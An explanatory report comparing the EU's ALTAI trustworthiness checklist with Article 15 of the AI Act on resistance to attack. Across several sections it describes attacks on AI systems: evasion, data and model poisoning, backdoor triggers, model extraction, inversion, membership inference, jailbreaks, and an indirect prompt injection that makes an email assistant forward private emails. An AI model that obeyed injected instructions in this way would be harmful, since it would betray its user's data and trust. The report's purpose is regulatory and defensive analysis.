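# Adversarial robustness and security requirements in AI trustworthiness assessments

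## What are trustworthiness assessments, and how are AI systems attacked?

A trustworthiness assessment is a structured check of whether an AI system has the properties people want before they rely on it, such as fairness, accuracy, protection of personal data and resistance to attack. For the last of these, the organisation completing the assessment has to state whether someone could deliberately make its system fail and what it has done to prevent that.

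### The EU expert group and its seven requirements

The best-known list of this kind comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 52 people from civil society, academia and industry that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group presented its Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation on a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements:

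1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone properly oversees the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation respects privacy, looks after the quality and integrity of its data, and controls who may use them.
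4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on society and the environment.
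7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and those it harms can obtain redress.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence turned its seven requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), which it released in July 2020 after a pilot with outside organisations. The second requirement, technical robustness and safety, covers attacks under the heading "Resilience to attack and security", alongside general safety, accuracy and reliability.

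### Who checks, and what follows from failure

ALTAI is a self-assessment. The organisation may choose the elements that suit its system or add others. A bad answer has no outside consequence, and the organisation decides whether to fix the problem. The result therefore depends on the knowledge of whoever fills in the form, which can be limited. For *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University commissioned by the UK government, researchers interviewed five client organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some were unaware of the AI in their own operations and its risks. The others recognised the risks but had nobody in-house who could assess them. Five interviews from early 2024 are weak evidence about industry as a whole, but neither group could have answered a question about adversarial attacks with much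 authority.

In a third-party audit, an outside examiner compares the system or its documentation with agreed criteria and reports the findings. The consequences of an unfavorable report depend on who commissioned the audit. A customer might cancel a contract, or a board might order repairs.

A certification body checks a product or organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. A holder can lose the certificate if its practice no longer meets the standard. The harm from being refused or losing a certificate depends on how much buyers insist on one.

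Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before a product is sold or used, that it meets legal requirements. If the product fails, the provider may not lawfully put it on the market. For some products, the law lets providers carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside assessor.

### An attack without a break-in

An ordinary hacker gains unauthorised access, for example by stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they have the same weaknesses. But a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from patterns in example data rather than following rules written by a programmer, and this gives attackers another route. An attacker may only need to supply an input or contribute some of the examples.

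*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a case from the pandemic, when several US state agencies used the face recognition service ID.me to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes, or images and videos of other people. Later, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences through the same checks as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud. None of this required breaking into ID.me, because any applicant could use the camera check.

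Attackers don't need much mathematics either. Researchers examined 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it, simply by cropping, masking or blurring images.

Whether a system withstands attack depends on the attacker. In a threat model, security engineers specify who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into availability (stopping others from using the system), integrity (making it produce the output the attacker wants) and privacy (extracting confidential information). For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add misuse (getting around the owner's restrictions on the system).

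Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and uses the same interface as any user. Grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. The man with the wigs was a black-box attacker who targeted integrity. An employee who could copy the model's files would require a different threat model, and evidence that the system had stopped the wig attack would not show that it could stop the employee.

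### The main types of attack

*Evasion* means giving a trained model an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make it err. A few black and white stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread a sign that a human driver still recognises. Evasion happens during deployment and requires the attacker to control an input.

An attacker with white-box knowledge can calculate the alteration. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *t* the wrong answer the attacker wants, the task is to find the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. The attacker computes how the model's output responds to small changes in the input, then changes the input step by step to bring the output closer to *t*. Without white-box knowledge, the attacker can send trial inputs and observe the answers; recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker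 can also train a substitute model, build the adversarial example against it, and use that example on the real target. This can work because different models often learn similar boundaries between categories.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious messages would get through. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours.

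To poison a system, an attacker needs influence over at least some of the training data, or over the model or its code. Vassilev and colleagues consider this access difficult to get in practice, and the real cases they list all involve systems that kept learning from outsiders' data after release. Large generative models may be more exposed because their developers collect text and images from across the internet, and some public datasets are only lists of links. An attacker who buys a few of the web domains on such a list can replace the content at those links.

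A *backdoor* is a result of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems so that a pair of sunglasses or earrings worked as the trigger. The attacker usually needs access to the training data, to plant the association, and later to an input, to set it off. An organisation can also acquire a backdoor by downloading someone else's model, and researchers have shown that some backdoors survive further training on the new owner's data.

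*Model extraction* means reconstructing a model, or a close copy, from its answers. For example, a firm could subscribe to a rival's online house-valuation service, submit thousands of invented houses, and fit its own model to the prices returned. The attack takes place at deployment and usually needs only query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. An exact copy is out of reach, but an approximate one is still very useful to an attacker. Researchers have also recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models (systems that generate text) through queries alone. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who holds a copy can prepare evasion attacks with far better knowledge of the target.

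In *model inversion*, the attacker infers information about the training data from a model's outputs, again at deployment and typically through queries. If a face recognition model returns a name and a confidence score, an attacker could adjust an artificial image until the model returns a given person's name with a very high score. The resulting image resembles that person's photographs in the training set but does not reproduce any one of them. Vassilev and colleagues treat inversion as one form of data reconstruction, a wider class of attack that in some cases recovers individual records.

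*Membership inference* has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If researchers trained a model on records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was among them also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Attackers target the deployed model, mostly by querying it. The attack works because training reduces a model's error on the training examples. In a common version, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below the average for training examples.

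In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of the developer's. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text. Attackers exploited a similar flaw in older databases by typing commands into web forms.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types in the instructions and needs only query access. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a document, web page or message that the model reads on someone else's behalf, so the attacker needs control over that material but not access to the system. For example, a stranger could send a message with hidden instructions that make an email assistant forward private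 emails to the stranger or send the same message to everyone in the address book. Both forms take place at deployment, but in the indirect form the legitimate user is often the victim.

### Robustness, cybersecurity and safety

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately chooses its inputs or training data to make it fail. Cybersecurity covers the whole system, including the model, servers, networks, accounts and stored data. Safety is about harm, whether or not there is an attacker.

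A hospital's scan-reading system can fail in three separate ways. If a tiny, deliberate alteration to a scan changes the diagnosis, the model lacks robustness. If an intruder copies patient records from the server, the hospital's cybersecurity has failed, even though the model may be working correctly. And if the model misses tumours in images from a new scanner, patients are harmed without any attack.

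Institutions differ on how adversarial robustness relates to cybersecurity. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats a model's lack of robustness as a cybersecurity problem, distinct from the use of AI to defend computers or to attack them. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. They hold that work on adversarial attacks is not a subset of security or safety and does not fully solve either. An organisation that calls its system "secure" may therefore mean the servers, the model or both.

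Some cryptographic methods have been mathematically proven secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences for these algorithms because the defences appear to work.

### Two ways of answering

One of the two main ways organisations respond to the requirement is adversarial testing, in which they attack their own system, by hand or by program, to find out whether and how often it fails. The broad form is red-teaming, in which testers look for any kind of flaw, including unforeseen ones. Many tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A penetration test, an authorised simulated cyberattack on a computer system, does not always include the AI model.

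The other approach is to restrict who and what can reach the system. Perimeter controls, such as firewalls, gateways and network segmentation, separate it from outsiders. Authentication checks the identity of a person or program before it may use the system, and authorisation determines what it may then do. For AI services, operators can also limit how many queries each user may send.

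## What does the EU expert group's list ask about attacks?

ALTAI covers attacks in a subsection of less than a page, "Resilience to Attack and Security". The subsection has six main questions, some with follow-ups, and a glossary at the back of the document explains technical terms. An organisation need not show its answers to anyone, so the amount of work a truthful "yes" requires depends almost entirely on how the questions are worded.

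### From the pilot list to the final text

The expert group included a first version of the questions in its Ethics Guidelines of April 2019. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, a web page that reproduces the pilot wording, has five questions about attacks. An organisation had to say whether it had assessed the forms of attack to which its system could be vulnerable, and whether it had considered different kinds of vulnerability, such as "data pollution", physical infrastructure and cyber-attacks. It also had to say whether it had measures to keep the system intact and resilient, and whether it had checked how the system behaved in unexpected situations. The last question was about dual use, where a system built for one purpose can also serve a harmful one. The group's suggested precautions went as far as not publishing the research or not deploying the system.

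*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) compares the expert group's pilot list with SQuaRE, an established series of international standards that uses formulas to measure each aspect of software quality. For example, the mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures. The security branch of the expert group's list ends in questions instead of formulas, such as whether the organisation has assessed potential attacks. Kuwajima and Ishikawa wanted SQuaRE's measure for preventing data corruption to cover adversarial examples, but they knew of no established or recommended technique for preventing these. The expert group would therefore have had no accepted defence to prescribe in 2019.

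The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The pilot used two online questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people, and participants could also share good practice through the European AI Alliance, a discussion forum. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. From this feedback, the group identified four things to improve: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and good practice. It responded with a shorter list, plainer questions, a clearer line between legal duties and recommendations, and fewer adjectives open to interpretation.

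The part about attacks grew all the same, from six questions to nine if one counts the follow-ups.

| Subject | Pilot list, 2019 | Final list, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through data | "Data pollution" | Data poisoning |
| Attacks on the trained model | No mention | Evasion and model inversion |
| Physical infrastructure | An example of a vulnerability | No mention |
| Protective measures | For integrity and resilience | For integrity, robustness and overall security, over the lifecycle |
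| Testing | Behaviour in unexpected situations | Red-team or penetration test |
| Dual use | A question of its own | No question, but misuse and malicious use appear among the threats |
| Certificates and standards | No mention | A question of its own |
| Security updates | No mention | A question of its own |

The most useful change is that the group now names attacks on the model itself. Someone from an IT department could have answered the pilot questions by considering only viruses and break-ins. The group also replaced the question about unexpected situations with one about red-teaming, which is more relevant because an attacker searches for the most harmful input, and ordinary testing may never find it. It is harder to understand why the group dropped physical infrastructure, since an intruder who can reach a camera or a server is as much of a threat as before. Organisations now have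 to think of that risk themselves.

### The six questions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI first asks whether the system could have harmful effects, for example on human or societal safety, if something goes wrong. The possible causes range from design faults and outages to attacks and malicious use. This is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes for nearly any system that people rely on. The group does not ask here how bad the damage would be or who might cause it. It writes of "adversarial, critical or damaging effects", and uses "adversarial" the same way when asking about low accuracy, where there is no attacker. It seems to mean "adverse", so a search of the document for "adversarial" will often lead to questions that are not about attackers.

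The group then asks whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, such as one under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, or complies with specific security standards. Of the evidence mentioned in the subsection, a certificate comes closest to an independent assessment. But an organisation can also answer "yes" by declaring its own compliance, and the group does not say which standards count. A certificate for the data centre could also support a "yes", even if nobody had examined the model. To be useful to a reader, the answer would have to include the certificate's name and what it covers.

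The third question is how exposed the system is to cyber-attacks. It is the only main question that can't be answered yes or no, so the organisation has to describe the exposure, but the list provides no scale for doing so. The follow-up questions are whether the organisation assessed potential forms of attack and whether it considered different vulnerabilities and entry points, such as poisoning, evasion and model inversion. These are easier to satisfy, since both concern what people in the organisation have thought about. A company that briefly considered evasion, concluded that its system was highly vulnerable and did nothing more could truthfully answer yes to both.

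The expert group asks whether the organisation has put measures in place to ensure the system's integrity, robustness and overall security against attack over its lifecycle. Nobody can prove a widely used machine-learning model secure, so in practice a "yes" means that some measures exist, not that they ensure security. The requirement to cover the whole lifecycle is more demanding. The glossary defines the lifecycle as running from design, data collection and training through deployment and operation to maintenance and disposal. A firewall around the finished service covers only the middle of that period. To answer "yes" honestly, an organisation would also need to protect the training data before a model exists and have a procedure for handling the model's files when it retires the model.

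The shortest question is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" It is a yes-or-no question. The organisation can answer "yes" even if every attack succeeded, and it need not say who did the testing, when, on which version of the system, or what they found.

Finally, the organisation says whether it has told end-users how long it will provide security coverage and updates, and gives the expected period. This is the only answer that is a number, but the length of coverage doesn't show what an update can repair. A flaw that a model picked up in training, such as a backdoor, may be harder to remove than a faulty line of code in ordinary software, which a supplier can usually correct.

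### What a "yes" leaves open

Suppose two banks use similar AI systems to check customers' identity documents. One hires specialists who make 5,000 attempts to get a forged document accepted, succeed in 4 per cent of them, and write down exactly what they did. At the other, a developer spends an afternoon trying altered photographs and keeps no notes. Both banks can truthfully say they red-teamed the system. The expert group sets no attack success rate above which the answer becomes "no", and it doesn't ask for any record that would let a reader tell the banks apart.

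The list also does not ask for a threat model, and without one a reader cannot tell which attackers the first bank's 4 per cent figure applies to.

Under fairness, the group asks for a quantitative analysis or metrics to test the organisation's chosen definition of fairness. Under reliability, it asks for clear documentation of how the organisation tests and verifies the system. Its questions about attacks include no similar request.

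The term "red-team/pentest" covers two different exercises. The glossary has a separate entry for each, and neither mentions a machine-learning model. A penetration tester may test only passwords, servers and networks, report that they are secure, and never send the model a hostile input. Such a test would have missed the weakness that let a man fool ID.me with wigs. An organisation can answer "yes" after either exercise, so a reader cannot tell which one took place.

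ALTAI uses "model inversion" in two incompatible senses. The group explains it in the question as inferring the model's parameters, but defines it in the glossary in the usual way, as inferring information about the training data. Inferring the parameters is a form of model extraction, which has no glossary entry.

If someone extracts a hospital's diagnostic model, the hospital loses a valuable asset, whereas if someone inverts it, patients lose their privacy. A hospital that goes by the question may consider only whether its model can be copied, while one that goes by the glossary may consider only whether its patients' records are exposed. Both will report that they considered model inversion. Extraction is on the list only because of what looks like a mistake.

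The explanations of the other two attacks, poisoning and evasion, also have gaps. The question describes poisoning as "manipulation of training data", and the glossary adds backdoors, but only those planted through the data. A company that downloads a finished model and trains nothing may conclude that poisoning is not its concern, although somebody could have planted a backdoor before the download. Both the question and the glossary describe evasion as getting a model to classify something wrongly, which suits a spam filter or a scan reader but is an awkward fit for a model that writes text.

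The list does not mention prompt injection. The group finished it more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and where it mentions chatbots, the concern is that people should know they are talking to a machine. The examples of attacks follow the words "such as", so an organisation can add its own, and an email that a language model reads is surely an "entry point". But the organisation would already have to know about prompt injection. The omission is serious for people who learn about AI attacks from the list itself, and the group presumably wrote it partly for them.

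The subsection also doesn't mention authentication, firewalls or any other control on who can reach the system, though an organisation could still count these as "measures in place" against potential attacks under the current wording. A company could answer, for example, that its AI service requires a login. This may be a good answer against an intruder without an account, but it is a poor one if the likely attacker is a paying customer, and the company can give it without having considered which of the two it faces.

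### Related questions elsewhere on the list

Part of what is missing appears in the next subsection, on general safety. There the expert group asks whether the organisation has defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use of the system, and whether it has a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new review of its robustness. A careful organisation could combine these questions with the ones on attacks, decide what attack success rate it will tolerate, and repeat its tests after every major change, but the group does not suggest this. Its examples of threats in the safety subsection are design faults, technical faults and environmental threats, and it mentions attackers only in a follow-up question about malicious use.

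The group misses a chance to raise poisoning in its questions about continual learning, where a system keeps learning after its release, as Microsoft's Tay did. Its follow-up is instead about whether the system might find strange ways to score well on its objective. An organisation in Microsoft's position could answer that at length without considering what its users might teach the system.

The closest thing to access control is in the third requirement, on privacy and data governance. For systems that use personal data, the group lists measures that include limiting access to qualified staff, logging who accesses the data, and encryption. These measures cover employees' access to data but not users' access to the model, so a company could strictly limit access to its patient records and still let anyone on the internet send its model unlimited queries. The group also asks only whether the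 organisation has put "any of" the measures in place, so a company that had just appointed a data protection officer could answer yes.

Under the seventh requirement, accountability, the group asks for a process through which third parties, such as suppliers, end-users, distributors and workers, can report vulnerabilities, risks or biases. It then asks whether these reports lead the organisation to revise its risk management. Such a process is especially sensible for AI systems because ordinary users often find new jailbreaks. The group sets no deadline for replying to a report or fixing the problem. It also asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, which is a weaker condition than a completed audit.

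All of these are elsewhere in the document, so a security team that receives only the page on attacks will not see them.

### The case against a self-assessment, and the reply

The most thorough published criticism of the list is *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, by Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023). They think well of the list on the whole, because it moved the debate from principles to procedures and helps organisations that don't know where to begin. They make the familiar objection that organisations shouldn't assess themselves, since an independent assessor would notice problems, and propose repairs, that the organisation cannot see.

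They also object that the list ignores risk. A system that assigns aircraft seats needs far less oversight than one that helps fly the aircraft, but the list has the same questions for both. This criticism fully applies to the questions about attacks, since an afternoon of testing might be enough for the seating system but reckless for one that helps fly the aircraft.

Radclyffe and colleagues also want the standard to reflect an organisation's size and experience, so that a start-up with a low score does not look worse than it should. That may be fair for governance in general, but it works less well for security, because attackers make no allowance for size or experience. If a start-up's system decides who gets a loan, its customers need as much protection as a large bank's.

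The online version of ALTAI turns the answers into a list of recommendations and a spider diagram with one axis for each of the seven requirements. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the score, or what the tool does with free-text answers. Questions about attacks share an axis with questions about general safety, accuracy and reliability, so a good score for technical robustness does not show that the answers about attacks were good. The recommendations can also be incomplete. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes a team of business and technical people who assessed a factory system and got lower scores on two requirements, but no recommendations for either.

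Radclyffe and colleagues nonetheless see a benefit in scores. They argue that if a firm with a high score suffers a failure, it can say that it did everything reasonably expected of it. This doesn't follow for attacks, because the bank whose developer spent an afternoon on the problem could say the same, with the same score. Their article is an argued review, and they did not check anyone's answers against the condition of the system, so it remains unknown how often high scores and weak defences occur together.

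Reliance on self-assessment is common in this field. McCormack and Bendechache say in *Ethical AI Governance* that the evaluation of trustworthy AI depends primarily on it. A survey of AI ethics tools, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that organisations use almost all of them internally, without outside oversight. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) object that the list's questions are mostly simple yes-or-no validations. That is about right for the subsection on attacks, where seven of the nine questions, including follow-ups, can be answered yes or no. Zhou and Chen would replace the checklist with an assurance case, a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries. The organisation states a claim about its system, supplies evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Experts or regulators then check the case.

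ALTAI itself contains a good reply to much of this criticism. The expert group calls its list an initial approach to evaluation and says that the questions are meant to encourage "thoughtful reflection", that a team from several disciplines should answer them, and that an organisation which does not know how to answer should seek outside help. In a disclaimer, it offers no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. On this view, the list is meant to prompt discussion, so a "yes" does not have to prove anything. A pass mark might even do harm, because people who want to pass would have a reason to stop thinking once they reached it.

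Some users report that the list works this way. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a study of AI tools for hospitals, describes an ALTAI session as a way to raise awareness and get experts from different fields to use words in the same sense. It also finds the list very useful, but only when combined with other good practices, such as common training for the assessors and adaptation to the sector. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, partners in the European project SHAPES judged the tool reliable and easy to use. These impressions come from people who filled in the list, and are better evidence that it starts conversations than that it finds weaknesses.

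The reply that ALTAI is only an aid to reflection answers the complaint about missing thresholds and evidence. It does not excuse the confusion over model inversion, because reflecting carefully on the wrong attack does not help a team. The missing threat model is also a defect by the group's own standard, because "who would attack this, and what could they reach?" is about the most productive question a team could discuss, and adding it would have taken one line. If ALTAI is only an aid to reflection, a company also cannot present its completed form to a customer as proof of security.

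In practice people do treat the questions as boxes to tick. The European Commission itself describes ALTAI as a checklist. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, from a European project that wrote guidelines on data protection, turns the 2019 pilot questions into statements with tick boxes. "Did you assess potential forms of attacks" becomes a statement that "the controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, assessed them. The boxes leave no room for answers such as "partly" or "not yet, because", which the questions allowed. One item is only half converted. It combines a statement that the controller has identified the safety risks of other foreseeable uses with a question about whether there is a plan to manage them, and it has a single box for both.

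Under the heading on fallback plans, PANELFIT's version keeps a reference to adversarial attacks that the final 2020 list dropped. The controller confirms that the system has a sufficient plan for these attacks, such as asking for a human operator before it proceeds. The corresponding question in the 2020 list covers errors "of whatever origin", which includes attacks but does not mention them.

### The list since 2020

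In July 2026 the European Commission still presented the July 2020 version of the list as final. That version gives "model inversion" two meanings and omits prompt injection. Researchers still use the list as a reference. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy*, an April 2026 paper on AI in medicine, treats it as a "procedural anchor" for putting principles into practice.

No one is legally required to complete the assessment list. The European Commission states that neither the guidelines nor the list creates legal rights or obligations towards third parties, and that the guidelines offer no advice on how to comply with the law. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which legally requires some AI systems to withstand attack.

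## What do the EU AI Act and its standards require?

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes resistance to attack a condition for selling certain AI systems in the EU, mainly through Article 15. Article 15 does not bind anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the duty to resist attacks back to the expert group behind ALTAI. The group's 2019 guidelines included resilience to attack under technical robustness, and the European Commission kept it there in a 2020 White Paper. The Commission's first draft of the Act, published in 2021, moved attacks into a separate cybersecurity requirement.

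The duty under Article 15 falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. It applies only to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, if they contain AI as a safety component or are AI systems themselves. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as deciding on university admissions or assessing creditworthiness. Limiting the duty to high-risk systems answers the complaint that ALTAI ignores risk, since the provider of a system that assigns aircraft seats would have no duties under Article 15.

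### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds. According to Nolte and colleagues, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the provider may leave some risk in place if it is acceptable.

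Suppose testers get a credit-scoring system to approve a bad loan in 4 per cent of their attempts. The provider could answer ALTAI by saying only that it had tested the system. Under Article 15, it must be able to argue that this rate is acceptable for a system that decides on loans, given what other providers can achieve. An authority can demand that argument and reject it if it is poor.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so the attack success rate would have to qualify as one of the "other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It does not require an equivalent statement about attacks, although elsewhere the Act requires the provider to describe the main cybersecurity risks and measures to the customer.

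Paragraph 4 is about accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backups. Systems that keep learning after release are subject to a further rule, because their outputs can influence the data they learn from next. If a recruitment system learns from the people a company hires, and the company mostly hires people the system ranked highly, the new data will reinforce any early bias against a group. The provider must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk as far as possible. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model that no longer learns can also change the world it makes predictions about, and become less accurate as a result. They think the provider may then have to act under paragraph 1.

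If outsiders corrupt such a system on purpose, as users did with Tay, paragraph 5 applies, which is about attackers. A high-risk system must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

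- data poisoning
- model poisoning, where the attacker manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model
- model flaws

This list is better than ALTAI's because it includes the poisoning of downloaded models, and its "confidentiality attacks" cover both extraction and inversion. It omits prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and Nolte and colleagues would treat at least jailbreaks as a matter of cybersecurity.

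The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out measures that are irrelevant to its system. A company that trained its model once, on data that never left its own servers, has little reason to watch for poisoning after release. But the provider is the first to decide which measures are appropriate, and it can make mistakes or abuse that discretion. The duty to document cybersecurity measures gives some protection, since an authority that finds nothing about evasion attacks in the documentation can ask why.

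"Unauthorised" is harder to interpret. The man who fooled ID.me with wigs had permission to submit a picture, but not to pose as someone else. A non-binding cybersecurity guideline from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), counts legitimate users who use a system for illicit purposes as attackers, along with insiders who overstep their role. This wide reading also fits the law better than a narrow one, under which a provider could require a login, treat everyone who logs in as authorised and ignore what they do. Paragraph 5 names evasion, which requires only an input, often from someone entitled to submit one, so there would be little point in naming it if the narrow reading were right.

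### Where the wording is unclear

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness from cybersecurity by whether someone caused the failure intentionally. A model that reads medical scans lacks robustness in the legal sense if it fails because the hospital bought a new scanner, and lacks cybersecurity if it fails because someone altered the scan. Machine-learning researchers would call both failures robustness problems, and only the second a problem of adversarial robustness. Because of this difference in terms, a company lawyer who asks for proof of cybersecurity may get a report on firewalls, while the engineers who know how often altered inputs fool the model file their results under robustness.

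The split also clashes with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where cybersecurity includes protection from accidental threats.

A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They suggest this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over what attackers do. This reading of the wording is plausible, but a lower standard for attacks would be odd in practice, because attackers look for the failure that does the most harm, whereas accidents happen regardless of how much harm they cause. No authority has had to decide the point, because the duty does not yet apply.

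Accuracy causes a different problem. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy when they replace ordinary inputs with altered ones:

drop = accuracy on ordinary inputs − accuracy on altered inputs

A smaller drop means a more robust model. By this measure, a model whose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent under attack is less robust than one whose accuracy falls from 70 to 68, even though it is still right far more often. The result also depends on how accuracy is measured, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", where providers choose the accuracy measure that makes their system look more robust.

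Similarly, the requirement to perform "consistently" is useful only once the required level of performance is clear. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency, but a system that attackers fool every time would also meet that definition. They also find it uncertain whether "lifecycle" means only the period of use or includes design and development.

Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research on attacks is about models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider should assess each component separately, including every model, and then combine the results. This would stop a provider from claiming that a system is secure just because its server is. It could still miss attacks that depend on how components work together. For example, a stranger's message can make the model in an email assistant forward private emails, even if the functions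 that read and send mail are both sound.

They also propose a test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI. The provider imagines replacing the model with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific. A stolen password would still work after the replacement, so it is not AI-specific. The test conflicts with the Act on spam filters. Senders can also get around handwritten rules by misspelling words, so the test would not count evasion of a spam filter as AI-specific, but the Act lists evasion as an AI-specific attack. The test is useful for separating server problems from model problems, but the Act's list should take precedence where the two conflict.

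"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. It could refer to programming errors, but the attacks listed before it work on models without such errors. Nolte and colleagues would read it as flaws that let attackers exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. That reading is almost circular and gives engineers little idea of what to look for.

Finally, paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Organisational measures include training staff and deciding who may change the training data. Other EU laws on security, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds. According to Nolte and colleagues, the omission matters somewhat less because deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take both kinds of measures to follow the provider's instructions. But deployers' measures don't help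 against poisoning, which usually happens before a system has a deployer.

### Does a certificate have to cover the model?

Under Article 42(2), a certificate or statement of conformity under the Cybersecurity Act also creates a presumption that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Article 42(3), under which a system counts as meeting these requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law.

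ALTAI accepts a certificate regardless of what it covers. Under the stricter AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act helps only to the extent that it covers the requirements of Article 15. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act, describes the same limit for a product's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Suppose the supplier of a scan reader has a certificate for its servers and login system. The certificate is valid for those parts, but because it could be issued without examining the model, it creates no presumption that the scan reader withstands altered scans or poisoned training data. The supplier has to show this in some other way.

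The word "cover" is vague. An assessor could cover evasion by attacking the model a thousand times or by reading the supplier's own description of its defences, and Article 42 does not specify which. The new Article 42(3) is also easy to misread. It omits the phrase "in so far as", which appears in the recital, so a reader who doesn't look up the Cyber Resilience Act could conclude that meeting that Act's general security rules is enough. The legislators state that the relationship between the two laws should not change, which is evidence against that conclusion.

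Among the uses listed in Annex III, the AI Act provides for outside assessors only in biometrics, such as remote identification of people by their faces. The provider of a credit-scoring or admissions system does its own assessment, as with ALTAI. Unlike with ALTAI, it must keep technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, and it risks a fine if it does not comply.

### Testing and protection as separate duties

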